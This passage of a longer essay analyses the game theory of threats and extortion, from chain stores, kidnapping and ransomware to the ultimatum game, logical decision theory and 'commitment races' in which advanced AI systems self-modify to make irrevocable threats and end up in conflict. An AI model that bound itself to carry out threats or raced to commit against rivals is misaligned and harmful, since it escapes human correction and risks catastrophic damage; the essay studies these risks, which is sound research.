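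Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with a slightly different doubt, and they calculate how often a chain that always fights would have to fight. If every rival has an alternative worth at least three-quarters of what it would earn from peaceful entry, the chain faces at most four entries when the initial doubt is one in a thousand, and at most fourteen when it is one in a billion. Neither limit depends on the number of markets. They conclude that predation "will only rarely need to be practiced".

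With a thousand targets and at most fourteen fights, the execution rate is at most 1.4 per cent, and it falls further as the series grows. But the limit of fourteen holds only if every target would rather give in than suffer the harm. Milgrom and Roberts also allow for rivals with such poor alternatives that they enter even when a price war is certain. The 20 per cent who refuse Alice are like these rivals. They refuse however good her reputation is, and she has to punish them to keep it.

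### Extortion with a few stubborn targets

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models extortion in which a fixed share of targets can only refuse, while the rest will pay if the demand is low enough. The extorter always demands an amount that the second group will accept, so the only targets punished are those who could not have given in.

Their extorter also needs far fewer targets than the chain store does. Suppose Alice has two targets left, and four-fifths of all targets are able to pay. Pressing the button would cost her $500 and the target $10,000. The first target refuses. If the second thinks there is a 6.25 per cent chance that Alice always presses the button, he will pay up to $625 to be safe. Since there is a four-in-five chance that he is able to pay, she can expect $500 from him on average, which exactly covers the cost of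 punishing the first. With three targets left, a chance of less than 0.4 per cent is enough. An extorter can lower the price to whatever a doubtful target will pay, but a chain store can't do this because its rivals only choose between entering and staying out.

Dal Bó and colleagues apply the model to a dispute about corrupt judges. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that when a judge turns out to have taken bribes, the defendants who did not pay should get new trials, because the judge may have sentenced them harshly to frighten later defendants into paying. Judge Richard Posner and others doubted that this happens. The model supports Ayres, since even a judge with few cases left has a motive to frighten later defendants, but it can't establish what any particular judge did. Ayres noted that Judge Maloney of Cook County, who extorted defendants, had sentenced more people to death than any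 other judge there.

Some targets refuse because they suspect a bluff. *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, by Smith and Varese, describes how businesses pay protection money because they fear the Mafia, which attracts ordinary criminals who pretend to be Mafiosi. Businesses then have a reason to test anyone who threatens them, and real Mafiosi must be ready to use violence against those who do. A racket's success can therefore lead to some of the refusals it later punishes. *Extortion*, by Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), likewise finds that gangs may destroy property even in a stable outcome.

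### How often kidnappers kill

Millions of people live and work where kidnapping for ransom is a constant danger. According to Anja Shortland's *Kidnap*, criminals abduct very few of them, and "almost all" hostages "come back alive". Shortland largely credits insurers at Lloyd's of London, who take control of international ransom cases and keep the trade predictable enough to insure. Families who bargain without such help may do worse.

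Hostages of terrorists and other armed groups die more often. Loertscher and Milton counted 1,483 Western victims, according to marioragazzi.eu's *Kidnapped by Terrorists*. Captors executed 110, or 7.4 per cent. Another 11 died in captivity and 12 during rescue attempts. The 7.4 per cent is only a rough guide to how often kidnappers carry out a ransom threat, because some captors wanted publicity or a prisoner exchange. It also combines cases where somebody paid with cases where nobody did, and the execution rate is presumably much higher where nobody paid.

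Guerette, Pires and Shariati studied a much larger set of ransom cases in *Detecting the Determinants and Trajectories of Homicide Among Ransom Kidnappings*, covering 9,469 kidnappings in Colombia between 2002 and 2011. They found that the odds of death differed significantly with the victim, the offenders and the circumstances, so an average rate for all kidnappers can hide large differences between groups.

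Selten also built a model of kidnapping, in 1976, which helps to explain why a hostage might die even though a dead hostage is worth nothing. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set it out and extend it. The kidnapper demands a ransom D and the family offers an amount C. The kidnapper never gains by killing, but may do so in anger at a low offer, with probability

a × (1 − C/D),

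where a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a is one half, the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing $900,000, and the police have no chance of catching the kidnapper. The family's best replies are then as follows.

| Ransom demanded | Family's best offer | Chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 0% |
| $600,000 | $150,000 | 37.5% |
| $900,000 | $0 | 50% |

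A kidnapper who knows these figures demands $300,000, the family pays, and the hostage goes home. A kidnapper who wrongly believes that the family values the hostage at $1.8 million demands $600,000, receives an offer of $150,000, and may well kill the hostage. The family's private information matters here as it did between states, and it may also prolong the bargaining. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) examined every ransom kidnapping in Sardinia from 1960 to 2010 and found that factors related to the family's ability to pay affected how long a kidnapping lasted.

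### Why ransomware may be different

Ransomware groups often threaten both to leave the victim's files locked and to publish stolen copies of them. The first threat takes no effort to carry out, because the group only has to withhold the key, and the second takes very little. If pressing the button cost Alice $10 instead of $500, each target would be worth $798 to her with a reputation for following through and $500 without one, so she would gain from punishing a target if she expected to face just one more.

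We should therefore expect such groups to carry out most of their threats against victims who refuse. If that is right, the share of threats carried out will roughly follow the share of victims who refuse. A campaign that persuades more organisations not to pay would make ransomware less profitable and might eventually reduce the number of attacks, but in the meantime a larger share of threats would end in harm. The websites where groups publish stolen data are a poor way to check this, because they leave out victims who paid quietly and those who refused and heard nothing more.

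### Refusing for the sake of the next demand

Targets can have reputations too. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann argues that giving in often costs more than the sum demanded, because it encourages others to make threats. Suppose Bob must pay $1,000 or lose $10,000. He would normally pay. But if paying would bring more than nine further demands of the same size, and refusing would bring none, he does better to refuse and lose the $10,000. This reasoning works best when the same target would face the later demands. When a family pays a ransom, the later demands mostly fall on other families.

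Governments are in a better position to care about later victims, and the United States has publicly declared that it will never give in to ransom demands from terrorists. The declaration gives the government more reason to refuse, since it would lose credibility by giving in. If kidnappers believed the declaration, they should prefer to take hostages from other countries.

The evidence for this is weak. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped. It counts 225 American hostages since 2001, the most of any Western country in the comparison, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America thinks that general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen drives most kidnappings, and that kidnappers rarely choose victims by nationality. The raw totals don't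 account for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places, so they could still mask a modest deterrent effect. Families and employers may also pay when a government will not, which would make its policy less convincing.

The harm from refusing is easier to see. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates kidnapped 130 Westerners, and more than three-quarters of them went free, but only two of the eight Americans did. Captors murdered three of the others, and an American drone strike killed one. Eight people are too few for a firm estimate, and al-Qaeda had other reasons to treat Americans badly. Still, the pattern fits Alice's case, in which the harm falls on those who refuse. It also suggests a flaw in Premise 3, the claim that nobody threatens a target that reliably refuses. A kidnapper who seizes whoever is nearby learns the hostage's nationality too late for a policy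 of refusal to prevent the kidnapping.

A threatener known for punishing and a target known for refusing can get stuck in a long and damaging fight. Kreps and Wilson study a version of their chain-store game in which the chain faces the same rival again and again, and each side suspects that the other might enjoy fighting. Both then have a reputation to protect, and they end up in a game of chicken. At every moment each side weighs the loss from fighting a little longer against the chance that the other is about to give up. If ten rounds remain and the chain gains twice as much from a round without a rival as it loses in a round of fighting, winning is worth as much as twenty rounds of fighting would cost. A 5 per cent chance that the rival will yield in the next round is then enough to keep the chain fighting. Even two sides that hate fighting can go on like this for some time, and if both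 enjoy it, neither ever yields.

### What keeps extortion rare

Extortion is fairly uncommon in most societies, and Baumann suggests that the possibility of retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons. Retaliation can greatly affect a threatener with many targets. Bob's own button raised Alice's cost of carrying out a threat from $500 to $2,500. If every target has such a button and uses it, a reputation for following through is worth only $300 per target, which is $800 in payments minus $500 in costs. Bluffing earns $500 per target, so Alice would have no reason to carry out a threat, however many future targets she had. At these payment rates, a reputation for following through stops being worth more than bluffing when the cost of carrying out a threat reaches $1,500.

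Targets could also punish the threat itself, whether or not Alice carries it out. A penalty of more than $700 for each threat would make threatening unprofitable. This agrees with *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, where Baumann argues that extortion works well only if the threatener can gain a lot compared with what it can lose and the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener.

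Policing has less straightforward effects. In Selten's kidnapping model, a 25 per cent chance that the police catch the kidnapper raises the best ransom demand from $300,000 to $400,000, because the family expects to get its money back a quarter of the time and so will pay more. The kidnapper is worse off only because of the punishment. Konrad and Skaperdas find that gangs may become more active when police protection improves.

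Heavier penalties for kidnapping can even lead to more hostage deaths. Iqbal and colleagues show that a kidnapper does best to free the hostage as long as killing does not reduce the chance of capture. If a freed hostage could lead the police to the kidnapper, killing may become the better choice, especially when the sentence for murder is hardly worse than that for kidnapping. This seems to have happened in Italy. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examined kidnappings there between 1960 and 2012 and found that deaths became more common after the penalties for kidnapping rose. The trend reversed when the government later raised the penalties for murder as well. A law that deters threats can thus make kidnappers more likely to carry out the threats they still make, unless it also raises the penalty for carrying them out.

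Coalitions of targets are another defence. Baumann considers what would happen if Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten always retaliate together, she can extort at most $1,000 from any one of them but risks retaliation from all ten. If they don't, she can extort them one at a time. Threatening all ten at once is awkward for her, because each would like the others to pay, and anyone who pays might still suffer if someone else refuses. Baumann is not confident that splitting up in this way would help, and thinks joining together might work better.

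Most agents have some interest in making extortion harder, since few can be sure they will never be threatened themselves. But each would rather leave the work to others. Agents with unusual values are especially vulnerable, because others have little reason to help when a threat targets something only those agents care about. A general norm against extortion would protect them better than sympathy would, because other agents could object to extortion without sharing the values under attack.

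### When several threateners choose the same target

A target who usually gives in might attract many extortionists. Baumann calls one version of this a threat auction, in which several extortionists threaten the same person and each tries to make the worst threat. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some are likely to carry out their threats.

He tentatively doubts that such auctions would work well, because each new threat makes giving in less attractive. Suppose eleven people each have a button that would destroy all of Bob's $10,000, and each demands $1,000. Bob can pay only ten of them, and the eleventh would still ruin him, so he gains nothing by paying anyone. Threateners who foresee this have no reason to join in. Expecting many threats also gives Bob a stronger reason to adopt a policy of never paying.

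This objection depends on the threateners knowing about each other. If there were only two, Bob would pay $2,000 and keep the rest, so a small group of threateners can still profit. But if eleven people separately set up automatic machines, each believing that only one or two others had done so, they would ruin Bob, even though none of them would have set up a machine had they known how many others there were.

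### Reputation and proof among AI systems

An AI system that could prove its commitments would need a reputation less. If each new target could inspect Alice's machine, she wouldn't have to ruin anyone to show that she is serious. Targets would also have no reason to test her, and impostors couldn't impersonate her. All the harm that threateners do to convince later targets could then disappear.

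Targets who refuse for other reasons would still be harmed. If the same 20 per cent still say no, Alice's machine fires at one target in five, as often as when she relied on her reputation. Proof would also allow people with few targets to make serious threats. With only two targets and no machine, Alice would never press the button, because two targets are too few to repay the cost. With a machine that both can inspect, each target is worth $700 to her instead of $500, so she installs it, and an average of 0.4 threats end in harm. Proof therefore reduces the number of executed threats if targets refuse because they doubt the threat, but has little effect if they can't pay or have a policy of refusing.

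Inspection might not remove the motive to build a reputation either. Milgrom and Roberts show that a chain store may start a price war even when its next rival knows that the chain dislikes price wars, if the chain isn't sure what later rivals know. Similarly, two AI systems that understood each other completely could still fight because of what a third system might conclude.

Threats that an agent could carry out only in the distant future are harder to support in either way. Baumann points out that if the harm would come long after the conflict was over, the threatener can't show its resolve by carrying out part of the threat now. It would also gain little from carrying out the threat when the time came. An AI system that had already secured its share of resources, and expected no further bargaining, would be in the chain store's position in the last town. Unless something still bound it,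 it would have no reason to spend resources harming a former opponent. Since some of the largest imaginable threats concern the far future, this point significantly favours the optimists.

The theory is less reassuring if the bargaining has no foreseeable end. Milgrom and Roberts also examine an endless series of markets, where Selten's argument doesn't apply because there is no last town to reason back from. If the chain cares enough about later profits, it can be stable for rivals to stay out because they expect it to fight any entry. It is also stable for every rival to enter and the chain never to fight. Many patterns in between are stable too, and the theory does not determine which one a group of long-lived AI systems would settle into.

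## The ultimatum game, where unfair demands are refused some of the time

When bargaining has no foreseeable end, standard game theory allows outcomes in which either threateners or their targets prevail. Many optimists think a better theory of rational choice would favour the targets. They usually explain why with the ultimatum game, an experiment in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The two play only once.

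Under causal decision theory, the standard account among academics, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Refusing $1 causes the responder to lose $1, so a rational responder accepts it, and a proposer who knows this offers no more. But people often refuse low offers. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an article that sets out the views of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports an experiment in which 96 per cent of responders accepted $5, 79 per cent accepted $4 and only 20 per cent accepted $1. Responders also seem to care whether the proposer had a choice, since many more accept $2 when the rules forbid higher offers. An attempt to influence what proposers choose would explain this, but a simple dislike of unequal splits would not.

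### Why a predictable refusal can prevent threats

Logical decision theory takes into account that other people may predict how an agent decides. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the contents are already fixed, while a logical decision theorist takes only the closed box because the prediction depended on the same procedure that now makes the choice. Taking only the closed box is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

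Such an agent is not especially inclined to cooperate. It gives up money only when someone else's choice depends on its own. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares points out that the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if whoever filled the closed box ignored what it would do.

Suppose Alice installs her automatic machine only if she predicts that Bob would pay her $1,000 to keep his $10,000. If she predicts perfectly, Bob loses $1,000 if he would pay and nothing if he would refuse. If she sometimes gets it wrong, refusing sometimes loses him all $10,000, but he still does better on average by refusing as long as she is right more than 91 per cent of the time. If she threatened to destroy $10 million for the same $1,000, she would have to be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Refusing is therefore hardest to justify against the largest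 threats, unless threateners predict very accurately. Optimists expect advanced AI systems to predict that well, especially if they can read each other's code.

A causal decision theorist who saw the threat coming could get the same result by locking the money away. A logical decision theorist doesn't need to do this, because it already acts the way it would have wanted to commit to acting. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a reputation for resisting blackmail as a reputation for following a rational procedure, whereas the usual view is that it's a reputation for useful irrationality.

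The policy covers only harm that somebody threatens in order to influence the target. A borrower following the policy would still pay the mortgage to avoid losing a house, because the bank would repossess the house for its own benefit.

### Accepting bad offers less often

A responder could refuse every offer below $5. But if two such agents disagreed by a single cent about what was fair, they would both get nothing. In a work of online fiction, Yudkowsky has children learn a more lenient rule, which Mikhail Samin (2024) developed into a general policy for dealing with threats. The responder sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but just rarely enough that the proposer would have earned more by being fair. For an offer of x dollars, where x is less than 5, the chance of accepting is slightly below

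5 / (10 − x).

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance under the rule | Responder's average gain | Human acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% |
| $4 | $6 | just under 83.3% | $3.33 | 79% |
| $3 | $7 | just under 71.4% | $2.14 | 45% |
| $2 | $8 | just under 62.5% | $1.25 | 27% |
| $1 | $9 | just under 55.6% | $0.56 | 20% |

A proposer who offers less than $5 earns slightly less than $5 on average, however greedy the offer. In Arbital's version, the average drops a little further as the offer gets worse. This is the most lenient rule that makes $5 the proposer's best offer. A responder who accepted each offer with a probability equal to the share offered would also make $5 the best offer, but would refuse $4 six times in ten.

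The people in the experiment refused unfair offers more often than the rule would, especially very low ones. The exception was a group who scored well on a test of reflective thinking. They accepted $4 offers 92 per cent of the time, so a proposer earned more on average by offering them $4 ($5.52) than by making a fair offer ($4.95).

Under the rule, the proposer also gains nothing by committing in advance to offer $4, because the responder still accepts with a probability just under five-sixths. Refusing is not extortion in Baumann's sense, because it leaves the proposer with nothing, which is what both players had before they met.

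### From offers to threats

Samin extends the rule to threats through the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. In this version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If both go straight, each loses 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin takes to be the fair result. If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves 97 per cent of the time, they crash 3 per cent of the time and the committed driver averages 1.85, slightly less than the coin toss would have given. They would crash every time if the other driver always refused to swerve.

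Crashes are this rare only because a crash is so bad for the threatener. The same method gives a very different answer for Alice. Bob should make sure she gains nothing on average by threatening him, so if she demands d dollars and pressing the button costs her c dollars, he pays with a probability just below c/(d + c). For a demand of $1,000, this gives the following rates.

| Cost to Alice of carrying out the threat | How often Bob pays | How often her machine fires |
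|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1% | 99% |
| $500 | 33% | 67% |
| $2,500 | 71% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 91% | 9% |

If Alice understands Bob's policy, she makes no threat in any of these cases. If she threatens him anyway, the less she stands to lose from the threat, the more likely she is to carry it out. Samin advises targets to refuse if they know nothing about what the threatener stands to gain or lose, in which case every threat would be carried out.

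Targets who follow the rule can also suffer because other people are easier to intimidate. Suppose they pay 32 per cent of the time and pressing the button costs Alice $500. She then loses only $20 on average by threatening one of them. If she can't tell people apart, threatening everyone becomes profitable once about 2 per cent of people always pay. If 5 per cent always pay, she threatens everyone and her machine ruins almost 65 per cent of all the people she threatens. The rule-followers could stop this by paying slightly less than 30 per cent of the time, but only if they knew how many people always pay. Arbital makes a similar point about offers and suggests that it may make sense for humans to treat low offers harshly when others accept too readily.

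Samin concludes that capable agents will very rarely threaten each other or enter commitment races, in which each side hurries to commit first so that the other has to adapt. An agent would gain slightly less from threatening than from cooperating, so agents that understood each other would look for a fair deal and hardly ever have to decide at random whether to refuse an unfair one.

### When both sides are honest and disagree

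The rule loses money even when nobody tries to exploit anyone. If the proposer sincerely thinks that 6 to 4 is fair and the responder thinks the split should be equal, the deal fails about one time in six, and the two lose an average of $1.67 out of every $10. They also cannot easily learn to agree on what is fair. Yudkowsky's fictional children reject fewer offers as they come to share an idea of fairness, but Samin thinks that adults bargaining with aliens probably should not revise theirs. An agent that lowered its standards whenever others refused its terms would give them a reason to refuse.

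Reasonable agents could disagree quite a lot about what is fair. Suppose two children earn 12 sweets by solving a puzzle, and the effort is as bad for the first child as losing 3 sweets and for the second as losing 1. They could compensate each child for that effort and share the remaining 8 sweets equally, so the first gets 7 and the second gets 5. Or they could divide all 12 in proportion to effort, so the first gets 9 and the second gets 3. If the first child proposes 9 to 3 and the second thinks 7 to 5 is fair, then under the rule they both get nothing about 22 per cent of the time.

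The losses could be larger in complicated negotiations. Suppose a treaty has ten clauses, the parties disagree about each as they did over 6 to 4, and failure on any one clause means there is no treaty. If they settle each clause separately, they will agree on a treaty only 16 per cent of the time. Capable agents would surely try to avoid this by bargaining over the package as a whole, so that only one refusal was possible. They could also give way on the clauses that mattered less to them. But they would still need some way to compare gains across all ten clauses, and they could disagree about that too. The losses from the rule are therefore hard to predict, though it doesn't follow that they would usually be large.

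According to Arbital, Yudkowsky developed his approach after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining rule can both avoid all waste and ensure that nobody has a reason to lie about what they want. *Cooperative Oracles* extends an earlier form of this approach to games with many players, each with a set of outcomes it regards as fair.

The amount of suffering depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. When a trade fails, the parties lose what they would have gained, but when a target refuses a threat, somebody may do serious harm. Honest disagreement can cause that harm too. Suppose Alice believes that Bob owes her $1,000 and regards her button as a penalty for not paying, while Bob thinks he owes her nothing. Her policy is to punish debtors so that people pay what they owe, and his is to resist extortion so that people don't try it. Both are guarding against what they see as exploitation,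 and if neither learns of the other's view in time, Bob will probably be ruined.

### Offers that keep coming

A proposer who can make another offer after a refusal can exploit the simple rule. If the responder applies the rule afresh to each offer, and the proposer starts at $1 and adds a dollar after every refusal, they always reach a deal, but the proposer gets $8.33 on average and the responder only $1.67. Even if the responder accepts nothing below $5 after the first refusal, the proposer can offer $1, then $5 if that is refused, and still average $7.22.

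Samin suggests turning down every opening offer from such a proposer, explaining the rule, and using the dice only for an offer that really is final. This would work if the proposer could show that no further offer was possible. But in ordinary business, people have good reasons to come back with a better price. They may have tried an alternative that went badly, or learned that the goods were worth more than they thought. Refusing to reopen talks loses some of these deals, but reopening them invites low first offers. The responder often can't tell whether a new offer reflects new information or is a tactic. The same difficulty would apply to sanctions and other continuing harms, where the threatener can keep returning with new terms.

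When a bargainer uses dice to decide whether to refuse, the other side may not be able to check the roll. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told a manager in advance how likely the employee was to stay after each possible performance rating, from certain for the best to 50 per cent for the worst. The rating was average, which meant a 90 per cent chance of staying. The employee rolled a ten-sided die in private and stayed. The manager had declined an offer to make the random choice checkable, and so had to trust the employee about the result. A threatener has much less reason to hold back if it suspects that the target will ignore a roll that means refusing, because giving in would suit the target better at that moment.

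### Why the threatener can be just as stubborn

James Faville of the Center on Long-Term Risk raises a more basic objection. A target can adopt a policy that doesn't depend on what the threatener does, such as refusing every threat, or applying Yudkowsky's rule to every threat regardless of why someone made it. The target hopes that threateners will notice this and leave the target alone. But a threatener can also adopt an independent policy, such as threatening anyone who would be better off giving in, whether or not the target actually would. The threatener hopes that targets will notice this and comply. So the target's reason for ignoring threats is also a reason for the threatener to ignore refusals.

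Samin is right that nobody profits by threatening an agent with a fixed policy of refusing, but refusing is also unprofitable when the threatener has a fixed policy of carrying out its threats. The two programs that could read each other's source code faced the same stand-off. Logical decision theory alone does not determine which side should adapt.

Bob could try a more flexible policy, refusing more often when Alice has accurately predicted his response before deciding whether to threaten him, and less often when she has not. He would then suffer less from threateners who never considered how he would respond, but the policy would also give Alice a reason not to consider his response.

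Arbital says that a logical decision theorist can take $9 out of $10 in either role when bargaining with a causal one. It acknowledges that when two logical decision theorists meet, the situation seems at first to turn into "precommitment warfare", and that nobody has derived a formal solution. Yudkowsky's rule is an informal proposal for what a solution might look like. He has agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and says he was describing properties a solution would need.

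### Agents that make themselves like boulders

The dispute is clearer when the opponent cannot adapt, as with a rock that has "$9" painted on it, which stands for a player that always demands $9 of the $10. If a logical decision theorist accepted the remaining $1, the rock would do better than any reasoning agent. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent avoids this by accepting at most about 55 per cent of the time, so that the rock averages less than $5. Arbital recommends the same treatment for a robot whose designer programmed it to refuse less than $9. But a farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody designed the field to exploit farmers.

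Critics answer that a driver who sees a boulder rolling down a hill should obviously swerve. If everyone swerves for boulders, a threatener has a reason to become as much like a boulder as possible. Businesses already do something like this when they use customer service staff who have no authority to offer a refund. Samin replies that the cause of the boulder matters. An agent swerves for a natural boulder because swerving doesn't bring more boulders down the hill, but it resists one that somebody made or sent to influence it. Becoming like a boulder because some agents might swerve is also a threat, so the agent would resist that too.

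This is a good answer when the target can find out where the boulder came from. When it can't, the right response depends on its beliefs. Soares explains that a logical decision theorist decides how to treat a rock based on what other opponents it expects to meet and how they would react to its behaviour. A target that would lose a great deal in a collision might reasonably swerve even if the boulder was probably a disguised threat. Threateners could exploit this caution, and they would have the most incentive to do so when the potential harm was greatest. Identifying the sender also doesn't help if the sender committed long ago and can no longer call the boulder back.

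### What could favour targets or threateners

Some differences between targets and threateners might still settle the matter. Faville mentions that targets could cooperate with each other, but that other differences could favour threateners.

Resistance to exploitation might also protect targets. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) uses "consequentialist" for an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences and doesn't care whether someone's malicious behaviour created its present options. He has since argued that aggressive commitments are most tempting when almost everyone else is such a consequentialist. Real agents usually acquire some resistance to exploitation through evolution, culture or training. A bully who meets many resistant agents wastes resources on fights and may provoke them to unite against it. Kokotajlo expects advanced AI systems to manage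 these problems better than people do, but he still considers the problems a priority.

On the other hand, people often give in to threats, as when families pay ransoms. AI systems that learned from people or deferred to them might do the same, and even a few such systems could make threats worthwhile. The target also often has more to lose from a clash. If Alice threatens Bob and neither backs down, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000, so a policy of never giving in is a much bigger gamble for him. None of these considerations seems strong enough to decide the question on its own, and nobody has shown what they imply together.

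### Whether all advanced agents would reason alike

Optimists could avoid the symmetry problem if all sufficiently capable agents reasoned the same way. Each would know that by choosing a fair policy it was in effect choosing one for the others too. Samin thinks training will probably produce agents that do whatever wins. If the fair policy wins, they should all find it.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni gave several reasons to doubt this. One is that the solution to the prisoner's dilemma, which optimists often cite as a precedent, does not apply to bargaining, where the agents want different outcomes.

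AI systems may also face important negotiations long before they have perfected their reasoning. Two systems that accept the same decision theory could still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations, so one system's choice may not reveal the other's.

There may also be no single best way to bargain for all AI systems to discover, because how well a method works depends on the opponents it meets. An AI system whose early rivals mostly gave in could learn that large demands work, while another whose rivals resisted could learn to make modest ones. Both would have learned correctly from their own experience, but they could still clash when they met. DiGiovanni also doubts that competition would favour logical decision theory in particular. Causal decision theorists can make commitments that bring many of the same benefits,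 and some training methods produce agents that reason causally in problems like Newcomb's.

Better reasoning helps two bargainers find ways to avoid conflict, but it also helps each of them find ways to claim a larger share, and it is an open question whether the first effect outpaces the second. A common reply is that superintelligent systems would solve a problem like this even if people cannot. That is a sensible expectation for problems whose difficulty stays fixed, but bargaining can get harder as the other side improves. Similarly, a program that keeps improving at the board game Go will eventually beat every human, but it won't find it any easier to beat an equally improved copy of itself.

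Human experts have not converged. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why he thinks a leading version of logical decision theory is wrong. He had refereed a paper on it by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal that rejected the paper. Disagreement among people is only weak evidence about much more capable minds, but it suggests that any right answer is far from obvious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) illustrates how such solutions can fail. Its author first argued that agents could easily resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed, but then found a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method could stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

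DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. More kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, so aggressive demands are riskier and should be uncommon. This risk can be a strong deterrent. In Samin's game of chicken, where two drivers choose at the same moment, going straight is worth the risk only for a driver who is more than 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve. If a crash meant a loss of 10 for each driver instead of 100, the threshold would be 64 per cent. Agents with unusual values or very confident beliefs might take such gambles, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to be sure that advanced AI systems will never be like that.

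The unproved step is the second half of Premise 3, that nobody threatens a target that reliably refuses. Yudkowsky's rule makes threats unprofitable if threateners learn the target's policy and adjust their own to it. To complete the argument, optimists would have to show why threateners would do this when they could gain by making targets adjust to them.

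## Two AI systems that commit to incompatible demands

Premise 4 of the optimistic argument is that each side learns of the other's commitments before making its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which this is false. Two AI systems want the same resource. Each can build a successor that will demand 60 per cent of it and can't accept less. Each finds out what the other has built only after a delay.

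Suppose, for illustration, that two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each need an hour to verify the other's commitments. At noon Alice builds a successor that demands 60 per cent and will fight unless Bob accepts the other 40. At half past twelve Bob checks, finds no sign of a commitment, and builds a successor that makes the same demand of Alice. He learns about her successor at one o'clock, and she learns about his half an hour later. Both systems would now rather take 40 per cent than fight, but they have handed the decision to successors that can't back down, and both successors carry out their threats.

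Even if Bob waited longer, he could never be sure that Alice hadn't just committed, because the most recent hour is always hidden from him. Faster verification would help a great deal if each system committed at a random moment in the same day. A delay of an hour would then lead to a clash about 8 per cent of the time, and a delay of a minute about 0.14 per cent. But the timing would be far from random if both systems had a reason to commit as soon as they could.

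### Why agents might race to commit

Kokotajlo described such a reason in 2019. A consequentialist, as he uses the term, gives in to a credible threat when resisting would leave it worse off, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it. A target that fears later demands has a reason to resist, but sometimes the stakes are so high that it gives in anyway.

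Committing first here mostly means committing before learning of a rival's commitment, rather than earlier in time. An agent that has learned of a rival's commitment will adapt to it. Thinking for longer can therefore be a disadvantage, because an agent that works out what its rivals have probably committed to will give way to them, and rivals who foresee this have a reason to demand more. All of them would do better if everyone studied the situation before committing to anything, but each gains by committing a little before the rest. As a result, they may make permanent choices while they still understand little about bargaining.

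Kokotajlo thinks the motive to hurry would make even capable systems commit sooner than they otherwise should, possibly before they were as wise about this danger as the people who now worry about it. He agrees that they would also hold back to some extent, because they would want to learn more and choose a better commitment.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that costly fights are rare among people. Part of his answer is that people can seldom bind themselves completely. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. She couldn't have kept it up, but an AI system might make a commitment like that permanent by changing its own code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people are. These are good reasons not to rely on the human record, but we can't infer from them how often AI systems would clash. Kokotajlo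 doesn't regard disaster as the default outcome, and he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes the time pressure, arguing that an agent can think for as long as it likes before it reads the other side's commitment, which is the only important deadline. Its author later became less confident, since an agent that thinks hard about bargaining may imagine its opponent accurately enough to be unintentionally influenced by it. Two systems competing for the same resource on Earth would also face ordinary deadlines, such as the moment when one of them could take it.

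### Two standards of fairness

Agents can clash even if they only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

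The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable ways of dividing things fairly. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and Alice has no use for more than 50. The product of their gains is greatest when each gets 50. But Alice could get at most 50 and Bob 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Bob twice as much as Alice, about 67 units to 33. If Alice enforces the Nash solution and Bob enforces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they demand about 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is trying to take 17 units too many.

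If the standards were swapped, Alice would ask for 33 and Bob for 50, with units left over. The agents clash only if each has adopted the standard that favours it. Two agents that chose between these standards by tossing a coin would clash a quarter of the time. Agents that thought about fairness with their own interests in mind would probably clash more often. Like the bargainers in the ultimatum game who sincerely disagreed about a fair split, these agents don't want to exploit anyone. They are in a worse position than those bargainers because they bound themselves to punish before they met, so discovering that the other side was sincere doesn't help.

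### Demands of 60 and 40

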